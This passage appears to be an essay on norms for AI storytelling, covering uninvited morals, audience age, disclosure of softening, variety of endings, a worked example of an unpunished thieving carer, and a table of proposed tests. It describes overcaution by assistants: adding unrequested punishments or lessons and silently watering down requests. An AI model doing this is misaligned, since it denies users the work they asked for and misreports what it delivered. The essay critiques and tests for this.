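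Software can also judge works badly. PEN America called a school district's use of AI to review and remove books "deeply misguided" in its statement *Using Artificial Intelligence to Ban Books Only Makes the Problem Worse*. An assistant that writes a new story removes nothing from a library, but it could judge just as crudely what young people should read.

These mistakes would matter less if age affected only how explicit a story was. Doubt about a reader's age may justify leaving out graphic violence, but it doesn't justify having the thief arrested, since a 13-year-old can read about an unpunished theft. OpenAI's own commitments on teenagers include "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults".

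An assistant can also use what people say about the audience. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more careful with instructions that unlock behavior than with instructions that make it more cautious. It could therefore accept that a story is for a class of children, but look for supporting evidence when someone who asks for explicit material claims to be an adult.

### Saying what was left out

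A softened story looks finished, so the user may never learn that the assistant held back. A writer who asks for a ruthless character and gets a troubled one may conclude that the idea was weak. Askell and colleagues object to Claude helping with a "watered-down version of the task" without telling the user why. They want it to be a "transparent conscientious objector" that makes clear it isn't helping, though it need not give its reasons.

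An assistant's refusals and safety warnings belong outside the story. In the anthrax example, OpenAI's approved answer keeps to iambic pentameter and calls mailing a toxin "a heinous crime". That is a reasonable way to refuse a dangerous request in the format the user chose. But if an assistant handled a murder mystery the same way, the detective might end up reciting the assistant's safety policy.

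Notes about what a scene omits can become preachy themselves, but one sentence is usually enough to tell a user that the drug's name and dose were left out. The harder problem is that an assistant can report only the softening it recognizes. If it habitually turns schemers into bullies, it may add no note because the change wasn't deliberate. The developer would have to find such habits by testing and then tell users about them.

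### Variety across many stories

Sameness is visible only across many stories, so the developer is best placed to check for it. OpenAI lists reduced variation across similar prompts as an advantage of explicit policies. Less variation is useful in responses to requests for help with a bomb, but not in fiction.

One simple measure is the chance that two people who make the same request get the same kind of ending. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of stories with ending i, that chance is

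Σ p<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>.

Suppose 80% of stories end in forgiveness, 10% in arrest and 10% without a resolution. Two users would get the same kind of ending 66% of the time. If the shares were 40%, 30% and 30%, they would get the same kind 34% of the time, and each story might be just as good.

A user might object that if forgiveness makes the best ending, some people shouldn't get a worse one just to make stories more varied overall. There may be a real loss in quality, since the modified training method that made writing more varied also slightly lowered its quality score. A developer can limit this loss by varying the ending only among options of similar quality, and only when the request leaves the ending open. If a user asks for a story that ends in forgiveness, the assistant should always write one.

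### "Write me a story"

A request with no details is the hardest case, because the user has not specified a subject, an audience or any preferences. OpenAI generally wants its models to attempt an unclear request and mention what information would help, since trivial questions waste people's time, but its examples vary with the task. A model asked for a Valentine's card for the user's husband should first ask about him, because a generic card would be little use. A model asked for a tweet about a bakery sale offers three versions in different tones and then asks for more details.

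When someone asks for a story, it seems best for the assistant to write one straight away and offer to change it. Many people who type a four-word request want to be surprised, and asking them a list of questions first would spoil that. But many will accept whatever comes first, so what the assistant writes by default still matters.

Always leaving out the moral would be a poor default, because the stories could become just as repetitive, with characters driving off in silence instead of learning to forgive. The assistant could instead vary the genre and include a moral only where it suits the genre. Some users would get a fable with a lesson, and others a farce or a crime story without one. The assistant doesn't know the reader's age, so it could avoid explicit scenes, but the story could still end badly for its hero.

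When a user asks for a story and specifies little else, the developer has to choose the mix of genres the model draws on. Copying published fiction would reproduce editors' tastes, and following users' ratings might bring back the preference for tidy endings. OpenAI writes that it doesn't want its own view of what is good for society to decide which instructions its models obey, but such a request gives the model almost no instruction to obey. The developer can publish the mix it chooses and make it easy for users to change.

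### The carer who is never caught

Suppose someone asks for a story about a carer who steals from a dying client and is never caught. Noreen looks after Mr. Tate at home and has been taking money from his desk for months. The story might end like this:

> At the funeral his daughter took Noreen's hand and told her the family could never have managed without her.
>
> "He was no trouble," Noreen said.

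If a novelist made the request, this ending could stand as it is. Noreen can have good excuses, such as low pay and a family that never visits, and readers may like her. Having her confess out of guilt would break the terms of the request. If the novelist pasted in a draft and asked only for grammar corrections, adding remorse would also violate OpenAI's rule that a model should change only what the user asked it to change.

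Other concerns would set the limits. Noreen could crush tablets into Mr. Tate's tea to keep him asleep, but the story should not give a drug and dose that would work. The assistant should mention the omission in a sentence after the story. If Noreen had the name of a real carer whom the novelist suspected of theft, the assistant should suggest another name. If the novelist asked for five endings, they should differ in what happens, not just in details such as the weather.

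A teacher of twelve-year-olds might want the same plot to discuss whether a wrong matters if nobody finds out. The assistant can use simpler language and keep the details of Mr. Tate's illness brief. It should still let Noreen get away with it, because the teacher asked for that and the story would no longer raise the question if she were arrested.

A teacher who asks for a classroom story may prefer the children to work out the moral themselves. The assistant could put discussion questions after the story, where the teacher can delete them. If the teacher wants a stated lesson, the assistant should write one without fuss. A teacher who asks for a new story every week would also notice if every thief had the same excuse, which gives the developer another reason to check that the assistant's stories vary.

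The third person uses a companion app, in which an AI character keeps up a long-running friendship with the user. This user may just enjoy crime stories, but could also be a lonely teenager, a dying person afraid of their carer, or a carer who has started stealing. The request would look the same in each case, so the assistant has to consider the rest of the conversation.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be more cautious when the company running an app has told it that users may be emotionally vulnerable. With Noreen, this caution should apply mainly to the conversation around the story. If the user said that money was disappearing from their own house, the assistant should pause the story and ask about that. Having Noreen arrested would not help someone whose real carer was stealing. Without such a sign, the user should get the story they asked for.

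Companion apps often tell stories through role-play, with the user as a character. This makes a fictional frame easier to misuse, and a note is harder to place because the story may never end. OpenAI's restriction on sexual role-play with teenagers applies even when the prompt is fictional, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. A theft in the story is a different matter. If the user wanted Noreen to do something the app did not allow, the AI should briefly step out of character and say so. Askell and colleagues want users to be able to find out what Claude can't help with, even if it can't tell them why.

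The assistant will sometimes misjudge the companion-app user. It may interrupt someone who only wanted a story, or miss someone who needed help. A rule that every thief must be punished would not prevent either mistake.

### How to test the norms

OpenAI has published a set of tests that covers as many of its written rules as possible, with a few examples for each. A few examples can work for a rule that a single answer can break. Testing for moralizing and sameness requires many more stories, along with human stories for comparison.

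| Norm | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No uninvited moral | Give models and people the same premises without a theme, then ask the models for fables | Models add more lessons than people do, or write fables without morals |
| Unpunished wrongdoers | Ask for stories in which the criminal escapes | Arrest, death or remorse that nobody requested |
| Limits on real-world harm | Request the same risky scene in a story where the criminal is punished and in one where he is not | The model refuses only one of them |
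| Known audience | Request one premise for adults, for children and for nobody in particular | All three versions suit only children |
| Openness about softening | Ask for scenes slightly beyond the limits | A milder scene with no note |
| Variety | Collect 100 stories from a model and 100 from different people for the same open request | The model's endings match each other much more often |

The test of risky scenes would show whether a model has learned something like the Production Code's compensating moral values. If it describes a poisoning only when the poisoner is caught, it is using punishment to justify the scene, although a dangerous recipe would be equally dangerous if the poisoner escaped.

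In the test of variety, 100 stories are enough to find a model's common habits. An ending that a model uses 5% of the time would appear in more than 99% of such samples. An ending that it uses 1% of the time would be missing from about 37% of them, so the test could underestimate the range of a model that has many rare endings. The human participants would need supervision, because people in online studies may get a model to write for them.

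These tests would show whether a model follows the norms, but not whether readers are better off. To find that out, researchers could give people a series of stories, each with and without its moral, and ask which version they prefer. They should ask after the first story and again after the tenth, since a reader who enjoys one explained ending may be tired of them by the tenth.
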